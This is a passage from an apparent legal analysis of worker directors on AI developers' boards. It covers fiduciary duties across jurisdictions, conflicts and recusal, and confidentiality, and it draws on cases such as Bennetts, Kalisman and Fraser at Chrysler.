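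A worker director who loses a vote can't use the board seat to get around these limits by suing other directors on the company's behalf. In *Schoon v. Smith* (2008), Delaware's Supreme Court refused to allow such a suit by a director who was elected by one investor's class of stock but owned no stock himself.

Even stockholders who sue may be unable to recover money from the directors. Unless a director has a conflict of interest, the Delaware Code does not treat a failure to balance as bad faith or disloyalty, and company charters commonly protect directors from paying damages for lesser failings. A charter can instead make a failure to balance a breach of loyalty. An AI developer could do this to make its directors take the duty more seriously, although the threat of damages might also deter good candidates.

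### The different duty of OpenAI's nonprofit board

The directors of the OpenAI Foundation serve the charity's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can match people at most valuable work) benefits all of humanity. The Foundation has no stockholders, so its directors don't have to balance stockholders' returns against the public good. They can consider the company's profits, because the Foundation's stake in the company pays for its charitable work, but only for the sake of the mission. The attorneys general of Delaware and California can go to court if the directors neglect the mission.

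This duty applied to the whole of OpenAI's board when it dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023. In a letter quoted in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025), staff accused the directors of lacking "competence, judgment and care for our mission and employees". The directors had a duty to care for the mission, but they had to care for the employees only as far as the mission required. That could still be a great deal, because a laboratory that loses all its researchers can do little for humanity. A worker director on that board who honestly believed that Altman's return would damage the mission would have had to vote against it, even though more than nine in ten employees wanted him back.

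OpenAI's for-profit company is a public benefit corporation, but its directors have a stricter duty on safety than Anthropic's directors. Under terms that Delaware's attorney general announced in October 2025, they may consider only the mission on safety and security matters, not stockholders' returns or any other interest. A worker director on that board could not vote for an early release to raise the value of colleagues' shares. They could vote for a delay to let tired colleagues rest only if they believed that exhausted staff were likely to miss something dangerous.

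### Britain: independent judgement and union membership

Section 172 of the Companies Act 2006 requires a British director to act in the way they honestly consider most likely to promote the company's success for the benefit of its members (the shareholders). In doing so, the director must take into account, among other things, the long term, the interests of employees, the effects on the community and the company's reputation. The director cannot put employees' interests ahead of the company's success.

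Lawyers call this approach "enlightened shareholder value". *Directors' duties in the age of agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares it with three other versions of the duty across countries with English-style law. The paper finds that employees have very little ability to enforce the duty themselves.

Section 172 would be especially awkward for a worker director of DeepMind's British company, because the Alphabet group owns all the shares. The director would have to promote DeepMind's success for Alphabet's benefit, however strongly the London staff felt about military contracts. If a company's constitution sets other purposes, its directors must pursue those. DeepMind could make the safe development of AI one of its purposes, but only if Alphabet agreed.

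Under section 173, directors must exercise independent judgement, but they may follow an agreement that the company itself has made or act in a way that its constitution authorises. A company's constitution could therefore require the worker director to consult the staff before certain votes. The director would still have to comply with section 172, so a staff ballot could not justify harming the company.

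Section 175 requires directors to avoid situations where their interests or other duties may conflict with the company's interests, unless the company authorises the conflict. An older case, *Boulting v ACTAT* (1963), suggests that this does not prevent a director from belonging to a union. The film-makers John and Roy Boulting were managing directors of their own production company. When a film technicians' union insisted that they had to be members, the brothers asked the courts to declare them ineligible, arguing partly that membership would conflict with their duties to the company.

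The Court of Appeal ruled against the directors by two to one. The majority reasoned that the rule against conflicts exists to protect the company, which can waive it, so directors can't rely on it to avoid joining a union. A worker director can therefore normally remain a union member if the company accepts it.

Lord Denning dissented, but lawyers still cite his explanation of the position of nominee directors. He saw nothing wrong with an outside body nominating a director, as long as the director is free to use their best judgement in the company's interests. He said it is unlawful for a director to be bound to follow the nominator's instructions.

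In an earlier case, *Scottish Co-operative Wholesale Society v Meyer* (1959), directors' divided loyalty harmed a company. The society had set up the company with two outside partners to make rayon cloth, and three of the society's directors sat on its five-member board. When the society no longer needed the partners, it cut off the company's supplies, and its three nominees did nothing to protect the business. The House of Lords ordered the society to buy the partners' shares at a fair price. A worker director who stood by while a union's campaign damaged the company could face a similar complaint.

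*Hawkes v Cuddy* (2009) is a more recent statement of the rule. In a dispute between two families over Neath, a Welsh rugby club, the Court of Appeal held that a director doesn't owe a duty to the shareholder who nominated him merely because of the nomination. He may owe the nominator duties under a separate agreement or because of another job, but these can't reduce his duties to the company.

The court also accepted that nominees may consider their nominator's interests if they genuinely believe their decision is in the company's best interests. A British worker director therefore has fairly clear permission to speak for the staff. Australian law puts similar limits on nominees, as shown by *Bennetts v Board of Fire Commissioners* (1967), which concerned a firefighters' representative and confidential information.

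### Germany and the interest of the enterprise

German law reduces the conflict by requiring every member of a supervisory board to serve the *Unternehmensinteresse*, the interest of the enterprise, which includes its employees as well as its shareholders. The German Corporate Governance Code, which Strine and colleagues quote, describes the aim as ensuring the company's continued existence and sustainable value creation while taking account of shareholders, the workforce and other groups connected with the company.

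This obligation applies to both groups of directors, so a worker director must also promote the shareholders' welfare, and a director elected by shareholders must consider how a decision would affect staff. Strine and colleagues conclude that worker directors therefore face no greater conflict in balancing these interests than shareholder-elected directors do. In Delaware, by contrast, directors of an ordinary corporation must justify helping employees as a benefit to stockholders.

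Worker directors also have the same rights as other members. In 1982 the Federal Court of Justice struck down a Siemens rule that reserved an extra deputy chair's post for a shareholder representative, because the rule treated members of the same board unequally. The most explicit statement of this principle is in the special law for coal and steel companies, which gives all supervisory board members the same rights and duties and provides that they are not bound by instructions.

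Before a full board meeting, worker and shareholder representatives usually meet separately with the managers and can raise their own group's concerns. At the board meeting, they are supposed to put their group's interests aside and consider only the company's.

Jens Dammann and Horst Eidenmüller, whom Strine and colleagues cite, argue that codetermination guarantees divided loyalties, because each side knows whom it has to please to be re-elected. Strine and his colleagues reply that every board has potential conflicts, and that employees have an unusually large stake in the company's survival. Few people can spread their work over many employers the way investors can spread their money over many companies.

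They also cite a European survey in which worker directors ranked the success of the business just behind employees' concerns and well ahead of anything else. This is only moderate evidence, since directors have a reason to say they care about profits. The survey also gives reason to doubt that worker directors will protect the public, because neither of their top two priorities was the effect of the company's products on outsiders.

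It is less clear how far the interest of the enterprise covers the general public. Strine and colleagues say that German board members must consider society as well as employees and stockholders. The Code's narrower wording mentions groups "related to the enterprise". Customers who use a model clearly fit that description, but people whom criminals use it to attack may not. Even so, a board could hardly ignore those people when considering the company's reputation and long-term survival.

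### Trustee, delegate or advocate

Lawyers and political theorists describe an elected representative as a trustee, who uses their own judgement on behalf of everyone they serve, or a delegate, who votes as the electors instruct. Some legal scholars would also let a director act as an advocate, who speaks for the electors and may favour them, but only within the company's interest.

Suppose a board is voting on whether to release a new model next week. In a staff ballot, 70% of employees ask for a two-month delay. Most worry that the testers have not finished checking whether the model can help with cyberattacks, and some teams are exhausted. The worker director has read the test results and believes the remaining risk is small.

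The trustee would treat the ballot as evidence, because that many informed people might have noticed something the board's papers omit. The trustee should therefore ask the testers and perhaps get an independent opinion. If the answers are reassuring, the trustee votes for release and accepts that colleagues will be angry. Air Products' nominees at Airgas behaved similarly.

Delaware courts describe this trustee role. Laster quotes an earlier ruling that directors "are not thermometers" that exist to register stockholders' changing moods. If stockholders can't dictate a director's vote, employees can hardly expect to. The trustee's independence also protects people who had no vote in the staff election, such as the public. But if the trustee never gives special attention to the staff's concerns, employees may see little point in electing one of their own.

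A delegate would vote for the delay whatever the test results showed. This is democratic in a simple sense, and staff could easily tell whether their director had kept a promise. But employees voted before the board discussed the matter and without seeing all of its papers, so a delegate bound by their vote could not act on anything learned in the meeting. If most employees had wanted a quick release to raise the value of their shares, the delegate would have had to vote for that too, even after reading an alarming test report.

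The delegate's role is also unlawful in Delaware, Britain and Germany if it means obeying instructions regardless of the company's interest. This is so even when the instruction is wise, because the director has not made a judgement. *Intruders in the Boardroom* (Sepe, 2013) proposes changing American law so that companies could opt out of undivided loyalty and appoint directors who serve only their sponsors. That would suit an investor who wants to protect a large stake, but at an AI developer it could make the board a place for bargaining, with nobody clearly responsible for the public.

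The advocate would make sure the board heard the staff's argument for delay, press managers about the missing tests and perhaps propose a compromise, such as releasing the model to a small group of customers first. If they still believed a full release was better for the company, they would have to vote for it. If the arguments seemed evenly balanced, they could vote as the staff preferred.

Critics of the traditional rule think it fits poorly with how directors behave. Gelter and Helleringer (2015), in *Lift Not the Painted Veil! To Whom Are Directors' Duties Really Owed?*, find it almost hypocritical to give employees their own directors and then seemingly forbid those directors to argue strongly for employees. They point to behavioural research suggesting that directors tend to favour whoever appointed them, partly because they want to keep their seats. Moscow, in *The Representative Director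 Problem*, also calls for a more realistic legal approach to directors who represent a particular group.

An economic argument also supports letting a worker director advocate for staff. *Constituency Directors, Loyalty, and the Corporate Objective* (Bruner, 2016) discusses the idea that the right to appoint directors can settle problems that long-term contracts cannot. A researcher who spends years on one company's systems, for example, can't write a contract covering every future decision about their use. A board seat gives the staff some protection, but not much if their director isn't allowed to argue for them. Following *Guilbeau*, one could reply that a group wanting firmer protection should negotiate for it expressly. Staff could ask for a right to refuse certain work, or for a fixed minimum testing period.

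The advocate's role is probably the best fit for a worker director. *Hawkes v Cuddy* expressly allows it in Britain. In Germany, the board must already consider the staff's interests. Delaware judges use the language of trusteeship, but the business judgment rule allows a director to argue for the staff if they honestly believe the company will benefit. The risk is that an advocate gradually becomes a delegate, particularly just before an election.

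The arguments the advocate can use depend on the company. The table shows whether each reason could justify a vote for delay, assuming the director honestly believes it.

| Board | The model may endanger the public | Staff are exhausted | Most staff voted for delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary Delaware corporation | Yes, if the harm would also hurt the company in the long run | Only if it would hurt the company, for example through resignations | Not by itself |
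| Public benefit corporation such as Anthropic | Yes | Yes, but the director must weigh it against other interests | Not by itself |
| OpenAI's for-profit company, on a safety matter | Yes, because of the mission | Only if it affects the mission | Not by itself |
| British company | Yes, if delay would promote the company's success | Yes, on the same condition | Not by itself |
| German supervisory board | Probably | Yes, as part of the enterprise's interest | Not by itself |

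A German supervisory board would not normally vote on a release, because the managers run the business. It could vote on one if the company had put major releases on the list of decisions that need the board's consent.

A court is unlikely to examine one director's vote closely. Gelter and Helleringer argue that for many decisions it makes little difference whose interests the law requires directors to pursue, because enforcement is limited. A worker director who votes for delay and loses has also done the company no obvious harm. The legal risk is greater if their vote decides the matter, or if they have written to colleagues that they only did as they were told.

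Candidates should therefore be careful about what they promise. A candidate who promises to vote against any release that the staff oppose is promising to ignore the evidence, and could breach the duty of loyalty by keeping that promise as a director. Candidates can lawfully promise to ask for the full test results and make sure the board hears the staff's concerns. Staff who think their director has argued too weakly can elect somebody else, but the new director will owe the company the same duties.

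## Decisions in which the director has a conflict

A worker director has a conflict of interest when something other than the company's interest could sway their vote. The conflict may involve a personal interest, such as their own job or shares, or one common to all their colleagues, such as a general pay rise. It may also come from a duty to somebody else, as it usually does for a union official. Having a conflict is not misconduct, but the director has to disclose it and, if it is serious, stay out of the decision (recusal).

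### From disclosure to the minutes

The director first has to work out what they stand to gain or lose. Under section 144 of Delaware's corporation statute, which the state rewrote in 2025, a director has a material interest if they would receive a benefit that stockholders in general do not share and that could reasonably be expected to impair their judgement. A benefit shared by all staff, such as a pay rise for 3,000 employees, can still count because stockholders in general do not receive it. But a rise of $5,000 is probably not a material interest for an engineer who earns $500,000, because it is unlikely to affect their judgement.

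Section 177 of Britain's Companies Act requires directors to tell the rest of the board about any interest they have in a proposed deal with the company before the company agrees to it, unless the others already know. The other directors will know that a worker director is an employee, but may not know how many shares that person plans to sell. In Delaware, section 144 of the General Corporation Law protects a deal from challenge if the disinterested directors who approve it know the material facts, and a director who hides a conflict may breach the duty of loyalty. Good practice in both places goes further than the law, with the director giving the company a list of shares, union posts and relatives on the staff every year and reporting any new conflict as soon as the agenda arrives.

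The board and the director then choose between full participation, discussion without a vote, and full recusal, which means leaving the room and not receiving the papers. Neither the Delaware nor the British statute generally forbids a conflicted director to vote. In Delaware, the vote doesn't count towards the approval that protects the deal. In Britain, whether the director can vote usually depends on the company's articles. The model articles that many private companies adopt bar directors from voting on deals in which they have an interest, and make the chair's ruling final if anyone disputes the right of a director other than the chair to take part.

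Full participation is right when the director's interest is small, or when most employees share it and the company is not negotiating about it. A director who has a real stake but knows something the others need to hear can join the discussion without voting. Full recusal is necessary when the papers themselves would give one side an advantage, for example by revealing the highest pay offer the company is willing to make.

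A director who speaks but does not vote should leave before the others decide. In Delaware, a motion normally needs a majority of the directors present, so staying in the room without voting has the same effect as voting against it.

Finally, the minutes should record what the director disclosed, which option the board chose and why, and when the director left and returned. British companies must keep minutes of board meetings for ten years, but recording this much detail is mostly good practice rather than a legal requirement. Directors who stay and lose the vote may also want the minutes to show how they voted. In Sweden, only a formal reservation in the minutes frees a director from legal responsibility for a decision, according to a handbook by PTK (2026), which represents white-collar unions. The handbook advises directors to warn their colleagues before entering one, since the warning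 may change the decision.

### Sweden's exclusion rule

Section 14 of Sweden's *Board Representation (Private Sector Employees) Act* (1987) bars worker directors from discussing or voting on collective agreements, industrial action and any other matter in which a workplace union has "a material interest that may conflict with the interests of the company". The rule depends on the union's interest, so it applies even to a director who has no personal stake in the matter.

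PTK explains that the law on board seats assumes all directors want what is best for the whole company, whereas the law on bargaining treats the employer and the union as opponents. Negotiations therefore never belong in the boardroom, and the company can't meet its duty to inform the union by telling the worker director. *Anställda i styrelsen* (Moberg, 1988) describes a 1981 Labour Court ruling that applied the same separation to the choice of a chief executive. The employer argued that the law on board seats alone governed the appointment, but the court held that the employer also had to negotiate with the union.

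Swedish employees therefore have a union to speak for them on the matters their director must avoid. If an American AI developer without a union adopted the same rule as section 14, its employees would have no one to represent them on those matters.

The Swedish act has a milder rule for organisations with scientific, religious, political or similar aims. Their worker directors may discuss the organisation's aims and direction but not vote on them. In *Motion till riksdagen 1987/88:A11*, two members of parliament, Wikström and Knutson (1987), proposed barring them from the discussion as well. They feared that the discussion would become a negotiation and give staff the influence over aims that the bargaining law deliberately denied them. Parliament barred them only from voting. A charity such as the OpenAI Foundation could adopt the same rule, but its worker director could then not vote on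 questions about the mission, which may be the ones safety-minded staff care about most.

### Decisions likely at an AI developer

The responses in the table assume that the director is an ordinary employee who holds no union office.

| Decision | Personal interest | Interest shared with staff | Response that usually fits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Staff pay, without a union | The director's own salary | A general pay rise | Full participation on the total budget; recusal on their own pay |
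| Sale of employees' shares | The amount the director plans to sell | A chance to sell at a good price | Discussion without a vote, unless the director gives up selling |
| Stock-market listing | An unusually large holding | Shares that are easier to sell | Full participation after disclosure |
| Collective bargaining | Pay under the new agreement | The same | Full recusal |
| Strike or research strike | Taking part in it | The outcome of the dispute | Full recusal on the company's response |
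| Layoffs as AI takes over work | The director's own job or team | Fear of further cuts | Full participation; discussion without a vote if their own team is at risk |
| Dismissal of the chief executive | A quarrel with the chief executive, or a promotion that depends on them | Loyalty, anger or worry about share prices | Full participation, unless the personal interest is strong |
| Military contract that staff oppose | A job or bonus that depends on it | Moral objections | Full participation, unless the personal interest is strong |

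Some of these decisions need to be split. In a company with a union, the annual budget may reveal how large a pay rise the managers expect to concede. The finance department can leave that figure out of the worker director's copy so that the director can still vote on the rest of the budget. When a company lists its shares, insiders usually have to wait about six months before selling. The director can vote on whether to list but should stay out of any decision to shorten that wait for employees.

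In a research strike, researchers refuse to work on a particular model or kind of model. The board then has to decide whether the model is too dangerous to train, and separately whether to negotiate with the strikers or discipline them. The worker director should take full part in the decision about the model but stay out of the decision about the strikers. If the director had to stay out of both, managers could exclude a well-informed critic from a safety decision by treating it as a labour dispute.

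A director who joins the strike also risks losing their job. America's main labour law protects many employees who strike over working conditions, but not managers, and a company could argue that anyone who votes on its policies is a manager. It is also doubtful that the law protects a strike aimed only at the company's products. The director's contract should therefore say whether they may join a strike without being dismissed.

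Suppose managers propose to replace 400 software testers with AI agents. A worker director from the sales team can vote, even though all employees may fear that their own department is next. A director who is one of the testers has far more at stake, but may also know which faults the agents miss. That director should tell the board about any such faults and leave before the vote. If the company then negotiates severance pay with a union, no worker director should help set the company's offer.

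Others may doubt that a worker director can judge their own boss freely, even if a contract protects the director's job. A financial interest can matter as much as the working relationship. For example, a worker director who planned to sell shares in OpenAI's pending share sale in November 2023 would have had a strong personal reason to want Sam Altman reinstated.

Moral objections to a military contract are not a conflict of interest. Every director has views, and staff may have elected an employee director because of theirs. But a director who is an officer of a union that campaigns against the contract, as the unions at Google DeepMind do, also has a duty to the union, and should speak but not vote. Under section 14, a Swedish board might have to exclude the director from the discussion too.

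### A director with $2 million in shares

Suppose a worker director owns company shares worth $2 million. The company plans to release a model next week and to let employees sell up to half their shares a month later. The safety team asks for two more months of testing. A delay would lower the price in the share sale by 15%, but the price would recover after the release. If the company releases the model on time, there is a 5% chance of a serious failure after the sale, which would cut the share price by 60%. The extra testing would remove that risk.

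The director's financial interest depends on whether they sell. The table shows the expected pre-tax value of their money and remaining shares after these events.

| | Release on time | Delay | Better for the director |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Director sells half | $1,970,000 | $1,850,000 | Release, by $120,000 |
| Director sells nothing | $1,940,000 | $2,000,000 | Delay, by $60,000 |

A director who needs cash and will sell half their shares in any case receives $1 million if the release goes ahead, but only $850,000 if it is delayed. A failure would affect only the $1 million of shares they keep, and a 5% chance of losing 60% of that is an expected loss of $30,000. On these figures, they are better off with an immediate release unless the chance of failure is above 25%. A director who keeps all their shares has the same financial interest as other long-term shareholders, and gains from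 a delay however small the risk is.

For an employee director, planning to sell shares is more of a problem than owning them, because a sale open only to employees is a benefit other stockholders don't get. The temptation to favor such a sale would be especially awkward at OpenAI's for-profit company, because its directors have a stricter duty on safety.

Ideally, the director should withdraw from the share sale before the board meets, and then vote. Going ahead with the sale could also be fraud if the buyers don't know about a serious safety problem. A director who needs the money should tell the board what they know about the tests and leave before the vote.

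Recusal could affect the outcome, because if the other eight directors split four to four on a motion to delay the release, the motion fails and the model goes out. Any rule for the employee director should therefore also apply to the chief executive, who may hold far more stock. Better still, the company could postpone the share sale until after the release, which would remove the conflict for everyone on the board.

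### Douglas Fraser at Chrysler

In 1979 Chrysler was close to bankruptcy, and Congress demanded sacrifices from the carmaker's workers in exchange for $1.5 billion in loan guarantees. Douglas Fraser, president of the United Auto Workers (UAW), persuaded members to accept cuts to pay and benefits three times in fourteen months, according to the Walter P. Reuther Library, which keeps the union's archives. The union wanted a board seat in return. The Christian Science Monitor's *UAW's Fraser* (1980) reported that the union's Chrysler settlement was worth $403 million less than those it had won at General Motors and Ford.

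Chrysler's chairman, Lee Iacocca, recommended Fraser to the shareholders, and on 13 May 1980 he won more than 98% of the votes. Fraser was one of 20 directors and the first union official on the board of a major American company. His two jobs clashed immediately. The Michigan Daily's *Fraser on board of directors* (1980) reported that he missed his first board meeting, held straight after the vote, to attend a meeting of the union's executive board.

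Fraser promised to leave the room whenever Chrysler's board discussed its contract talks with the UAW, and Iacocca said that he saw no conflict of interest. The promise dealt with the most obvious problem, but it did not cover decisions about closing plants, buying parts from outside suppliers or investing in new machinery, all of which could eliminate UAW members' jobs. Fraser wanted to take part in those decisions. He complained that unions at the bargaining table could only argue about decisions that companies had already made.

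He also believed that anyone who represented the workers' interests represented the shareholders' too. That was more convincing at Chrysler in 1980 than it would be at most companies, because bankruptcy would have ruined both groups. It would be much less convincing at a profitable AI developer choosing between higher pay and higher dividends.

Many union leaders disliked the arrangement. Lane Kirkland, president of the AFL-CIO, America's main union federation, thought it was wrong to treat a board seat as a substitute for bargaining. Some people in the UAW worried that Fraser's election had compromised the union's role as the company's opponent. But he stayed on the board until 1984, the year after he retired from the union. Owen Bieber, his successor as UAW president, then took over the seat, according to a biographical note from the Walter P. Reuther Library.

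### Unions with seats at competing companies

Before his election, Fraser announced that the UAW would also demand seats at General Motors and Ford in the 1982 contract talks. Recusal could not solve the problem this raised, because Section 8 of the Clayton Act, an American competition law of 1914, generally bars one person from serving as a director of two large competitors. The law does not require proof that the person did any harm.

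A union that sends a different official to each board might still break the rule. America's competition authorities argue that an organisation breaks it by choosing directors for two competitors if those directors act as its deputies. The courts have not fully settled when this applies. It is easier to argue that a seat belongs to the union if it passes from one union president to the next, as Chrysler's did.

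Sweden's rule is less strict than section 8 of the US Clayton Act, which companies can't waive. Section 9 of Sweden's act on employee board representation normally stops one person from representing staff on two companies' boards, but the companies can agree to allow it, or a tribunal can give permission.

Anthropic and OpenAI sell competing models, so one union should not choose directors for both. It would be safer for the staff of each company to elect a colleague who takes no instructions from the union. Even then, the two directors must not exchange plans for prices, pay or release dates. The Sherman Act bans agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain competition, and the companies could reach one through these directors. Unions have some protection from American competition law when they bargain over pay and conditions, but this probably would not cover an agreement between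 developers to delay their models.

American labour law also restricts union officials who become directors. The Labor-Management Reporting and Disclosure Act of 1959 forbids them to act for the union's opponent in matters connected with their union duties. If Fraser had helped Chrysler plan its pay offer, he could have breached his duty to the UAW. The Taft-Hartley Act of 1947 restricts what employers can pay to officials of a union that represents their staff. It exempts wages earned as an employee, but that exemption may not cover a director's fee, so the simplest course is for the official to refuse the fee.

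### Frank Bsirske at Lufthansa

Frank Bsirske led Verdi, a large German service union, and was also deputy chair of the airline Lufthansa's supervisory board. On 17 December 2002, Verdi held a short strike at airports in a dispute over public-sector pay. Lufthansa was not the employer in that dispute, but the strike disrupted its flights and cost it millions of euros. A month later, the union called a three-hour strike at Lufthansa itself. According to DW's *Lufthansa Workers To Strike Thursday* (2003), Verdi had demanded a 9% pay rise, and the company had offered an immediate 2.4%.

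Recusal could deal with part of the second dispute, since Bsirske could leave when the board discussed its pay offer. It could not help with the first, because the damage came from his other job rather than a board vote. In a 2003 motion against Bsirske, the investor lobbyist Hans-Martin Buhlmann accused him of using the harm to Lufthansa as leverage in a pay dispute that had nothing to do with the airline. He also blamed two earlier union leaders on Lufthansa's board for strikes in 1974 and 1992 in the motion, which he reproduces in a later column (Buhlmann, in *Buhlmann's Corner*).

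At the annual meeting in June 2003, the shareholder association DSW asked investors to refuse Bsirske his discharge, the approval of a director's conduct that shareholders vote on each year. DSW's *Latest developments in the German Corporate Governance System* reports that a majority of the votes present supported the refusal. Only about 46% of the share capital took part, so that majority may have represented less than a quarter of it. The refusal was a public rebuke but did not remove him. Shareholders can't dismiss a German worker director, and Bsirske was still on the board five years later.

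In *Schon wieder Bsirske!*, the labour lawyer Volker Rieble (2008) defended Bsirske, arguing that organising strikes was his right as a union leader and that nobody had claimed he harmed Lufthansa through his work on the board. German law deliberately puts union officials on boards, and what is good for the company is usually good for the staff too. Where their interests differ, Rieble proposed keeping bargaining and strikes off the board's agenda and suspending the union member's role in those matters, which is close to the Swedish rule.

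Rieble's argument is strong on whether Bsirske broke any rule, but weaker on whether the company could trust him. A supervisory board learns how much cash an airline has and which routes earn the most. A director who later plans a strike will still know those facts, even after sitting out every discussion of pay. An AI developer whose worker director also leads a union would face the same difficulty, for example if the director knew that a strike in a particular month would ruin an important training run. It would be better if the person who sits on the board did not also call strikes.

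Bsirske was in trouble again in 2008, this time for accepting a benefit from the company. The Local's *Union boss told to quit over Lufthansa flights* (2008) reported that he had flown first class to the South Pacific for free shortly before Verdi members walked out at Lufthansa. His board seat entitled him to the tickets, and Rieble thought the outrage ridiculous because shareholders' representatives had the same right. According to Stötzel's *Flieger, grüß mir die Südsee* (2008), Bsirske nevertheless agreed to pay the airline €10,000 for them. Even lawful perks can make employees doubt whether their director is on their side.

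### Whether recusal empties the seat

A critic could object that worker directors who must often recuse themselves can hardly act as directors. The Swedish rule excludes them from board decisions on pay bargaining and strikes, which many employees care about more than anything else on the agenda. If colleagues elected a director to win better pay, recusal defeats much of that purpose.

Defenders of worker directors reply that other directors have conflicts too. Chief executives leave the room when the board sets their pay or considers dismissing them. Investors' nominees have a stake in new share issues and in the sale of the company. Most of the directors who approved the sale of Trados had conflicts, but few people conclude that investors should not be allowed to appoint directors.

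A chief executive with a conflict also leaves the room, but the board still has the managers' proposal, and a finance director may be there to defend it. When the only worker director leaves, nobody chosen by the staff remains. A second worker director would not help with a conflict that all employees share. The board should therefore let a director who has to leave submit a written statement first. When it discusses pay, it could also invite a union official or another employee to put the staff's case.

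Recusal does far less damage to a seat meant for safety oversight, because an employee has no special financial interest in most test results or incident reports, except when a share sale or listing is close. The bigger danger is that other directors use recusal to silence a critic. A written policy should apply one test to every director, and an outside lawyer should advise on disputed cases. The board can also check the minutes once a year. If the worker director has had to leave far more often than the executives, the board should ask the lawyer to review each occasion.

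## What the director may tell the staff

Employees who elect a director will want to know what happened at the board meeting, and a director who reports nothing may lose the next election. But the other directors have good reason to keep the meeting private, because managers are unlikely to bring bad news or half-formed plans to the board if thousands of people will read about them the next day. Directors generally have much wider rights to receive information than to pass it on, and a worker director who reports everything could breach the duty of loyalty.

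### What the director is entitled to see

A Delaware director may examine the company's books and records for any purpose reasonably related to the position. In *Kalisman v. Friedman* (2013), the court applied this right to legal advice. Jason Kalisman was a director of Morgans Hotel Group and a founder of its largest stockholder. The other directors left him out of their work on a refinancing and withheld their lawyers' advice. Laster, the judge in the *Trados* case, ruled largely in his favour. He held that a board can keep its lawyers' advice from a director only if the director agreed to this beforehand, the board openly formed a committee without the director, or the director and the company had clearly become opponents.

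An Australian case concerned Tom Molomby, a barrister whom staff had elected to the board of the Australian Broadcasting Corporation. In December 1984 he began asking about a law professor's bill for more than $33,000, because he knew of no record of the work. He later asked for files on several legal disputes, and for papers that the managing director had sent to other directors but not to him. The managing director supplied some documents and refused or delayed the rest.

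In *Re Tom Molomby and Geoffrey Whitehead and Australian Broadcasting Corporation* (1985), the Federal Court of Australia ruled that Molomby had a legal right to see the documents without explaining why, and that neither the managing director nor the board could decide the matter for him. One contract contained a secrecy clause, but that was no reason to keep it from a director, who would have to respect the clause after reading the contract.

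The court also noted that directors may have to show a need to know before they see the papers of a committee they do not sit on. A worker director who was not on an AI developer's safety committee might therefore have no automatic right to the papers that matter most. Going to court is also slow. Molomby won eleven months after his first letter, a month before his two-year term ended. The terms of a staff seat should guarantee access to committee papers and give managers a deadline, perhaps five working days, for producing them.

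A director who has the right to read a document may not have the right to keep it. Burke, Williams & Sorensen's *Court of appeal upholds order compelling public agency board member to return confidential reports* describes a California water district that let an elected director read some reports but not keep them. She took them anyway, and the courts ordered her to return them. The district is a public agency, not a company, but an AI developer could use the same arrangement for its most sensitive papers.

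### The firefighters' representative

The best-known case about a worker representative who wanted to pass on board papers is *Bennetts v Board of Fire Commissioners of New South Wales* (1967). The board ran the state's fire service. Local councils, insurance companies, volunteer firefighters and permanent firefighters who belonged to the Fire Brigade Employees' Union each elected members of the board. The permanent firefighters had elected Bennetts.

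In June 1967, on the union's application, the state's Industrial Commission made an award setting terms for the permanent firefighters. The board's finance committee obtained a barrister's opinion on the chances of an appeal and recommended appealing. According to *Nominee Directors and Alternate Directors* (1987), a discussion paper by Australia's Companies and Securities Law Review Committee, Bennetts asked for a copy of the opinion. The chairman agreed, provided that Bennetts promised not to disclose it to the union, which would oppose the board in the appeal.

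Bennetts refused. *Representatives and Fiduciary Responsibilities* (Austin, 1995) quotes his reply: "I cannot give this assurance. You know my position." The board voted to appeal despite his opposition, and he went to court to get the opinion without conditions and to stop the appeal. He told the court that he had an obligation to the firefighters and would have to report the board's decisions to his union's state council.

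The judge, Street, accepted that Bennetts honestly believed he owed the firefighters a higher duty, but held that he was wrong. A member elected by one group must put the board's interests before the group's whenever they conflict, and is not a "listening post" for the group. The court refused to let him see the opinion.

The decision was narrower than that phrase suggests, though a manager could quote the phrase to argue that worker directors must never tell their colleagues anything. Street required members to respect confidentiality where the board's interests called for it, and disclosing the document would have given one side of a lawsuit the other side's legal advice. Austin contrasts the case with Molomby's, in which nothing suggested that the director would misuse the papers. Courts normally assume that a director will use information for the company's benefit, but Bennetts lost the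 protection of that assumption by announcing that he would not.

In 1995, Austin found Australian law surprisingly unclear on what a nominee may report when there is no open dispute, and advised companies and nominees to agree on the rules when the nominee takes office. He thought board papers were not automatically confidential, but many companies were adopting articles that made them so. Britain's Institute of Directors, quoted by the Companies and Securities Law Review Committee, proposed that a director may disclose information if doing so is honestly in the company's interests. Agreeing always to pass on the company's management accounts would itself be a breach, because the director would have given up the power to judge each case. By the same logic, a candidate for a staff seat should not promise to publish every board paper.

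### Investors' nominees and the funds behind them

Delaware law is less strict about directors who represent investors. Laster wrote in *Kalisman* that when a director is understood to be a stockholder's representative, the stockholder is "generally entitled to the same information as the director". National Law Review's *Must designated business and corporate directors keep secret* points out that this seems to conflict with a 1993 ruling by the same court.

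Laster applied the idea again in March 2023. Ira Weiss was one of three directors of FairXchange, which the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase had bought. He represented venture capital funds on the board, and those funds went to court over the price. The company wanted to withhold legal advice about the merger from the funds. Delaware Litigation's *Chancery court rules director and funds he represented were joint clients* (2023) reports that Laster refused to allow this because there is an "implicit expectation" that an investor's director can share information with the investor.

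In 2024, the Court of Chancery limited what a director may share with the investor who nominated him. Funds belonging to the investor Carl Icahn owned less than 2% of Illumina, a gene-sequencing company, and campaigned for three seats on its board. Stockholders elected one of their candidates, an employee of another Icahn business. He gave the funds confidential and privileged documents, which they used to draft a lawsuit against current and former directors, according to *The Limits on Sharing Confidential Information with Activists* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2024). The court held that he had no right to share the documents and struck the passages based on them from the complaint.

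The Delaware Supreme Court's *Icahn Partners, LCP v. DeSouza*, an order refusing to hear an early appeal, summarises why an Illumina director could not share the company's privileged papers with the Icahn funds. The funds had no contractual right to choose a director and too few votes to elect one alone, and the director owed them no fiduciary duty. He had also agreed to follow Illumina's code of conduct, and Taft's *Recent Restatement on Scope of Director Sharing of Company Information* explains that this made it unreasonable for him to think he could share the papers.

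According to Morris James, a director may normally share information with a stockholder that has the power, by contract or by votes, to put the director on the board, or with one that the director controls or serves as a fiduciary. Neither case covers an engineer elected by colleagues under a nomination policy. But if a trust holds a special share that elects the staff's director, its trustees might claim the same access as a venture capital fund, because the trust has the power to put that director on the board.

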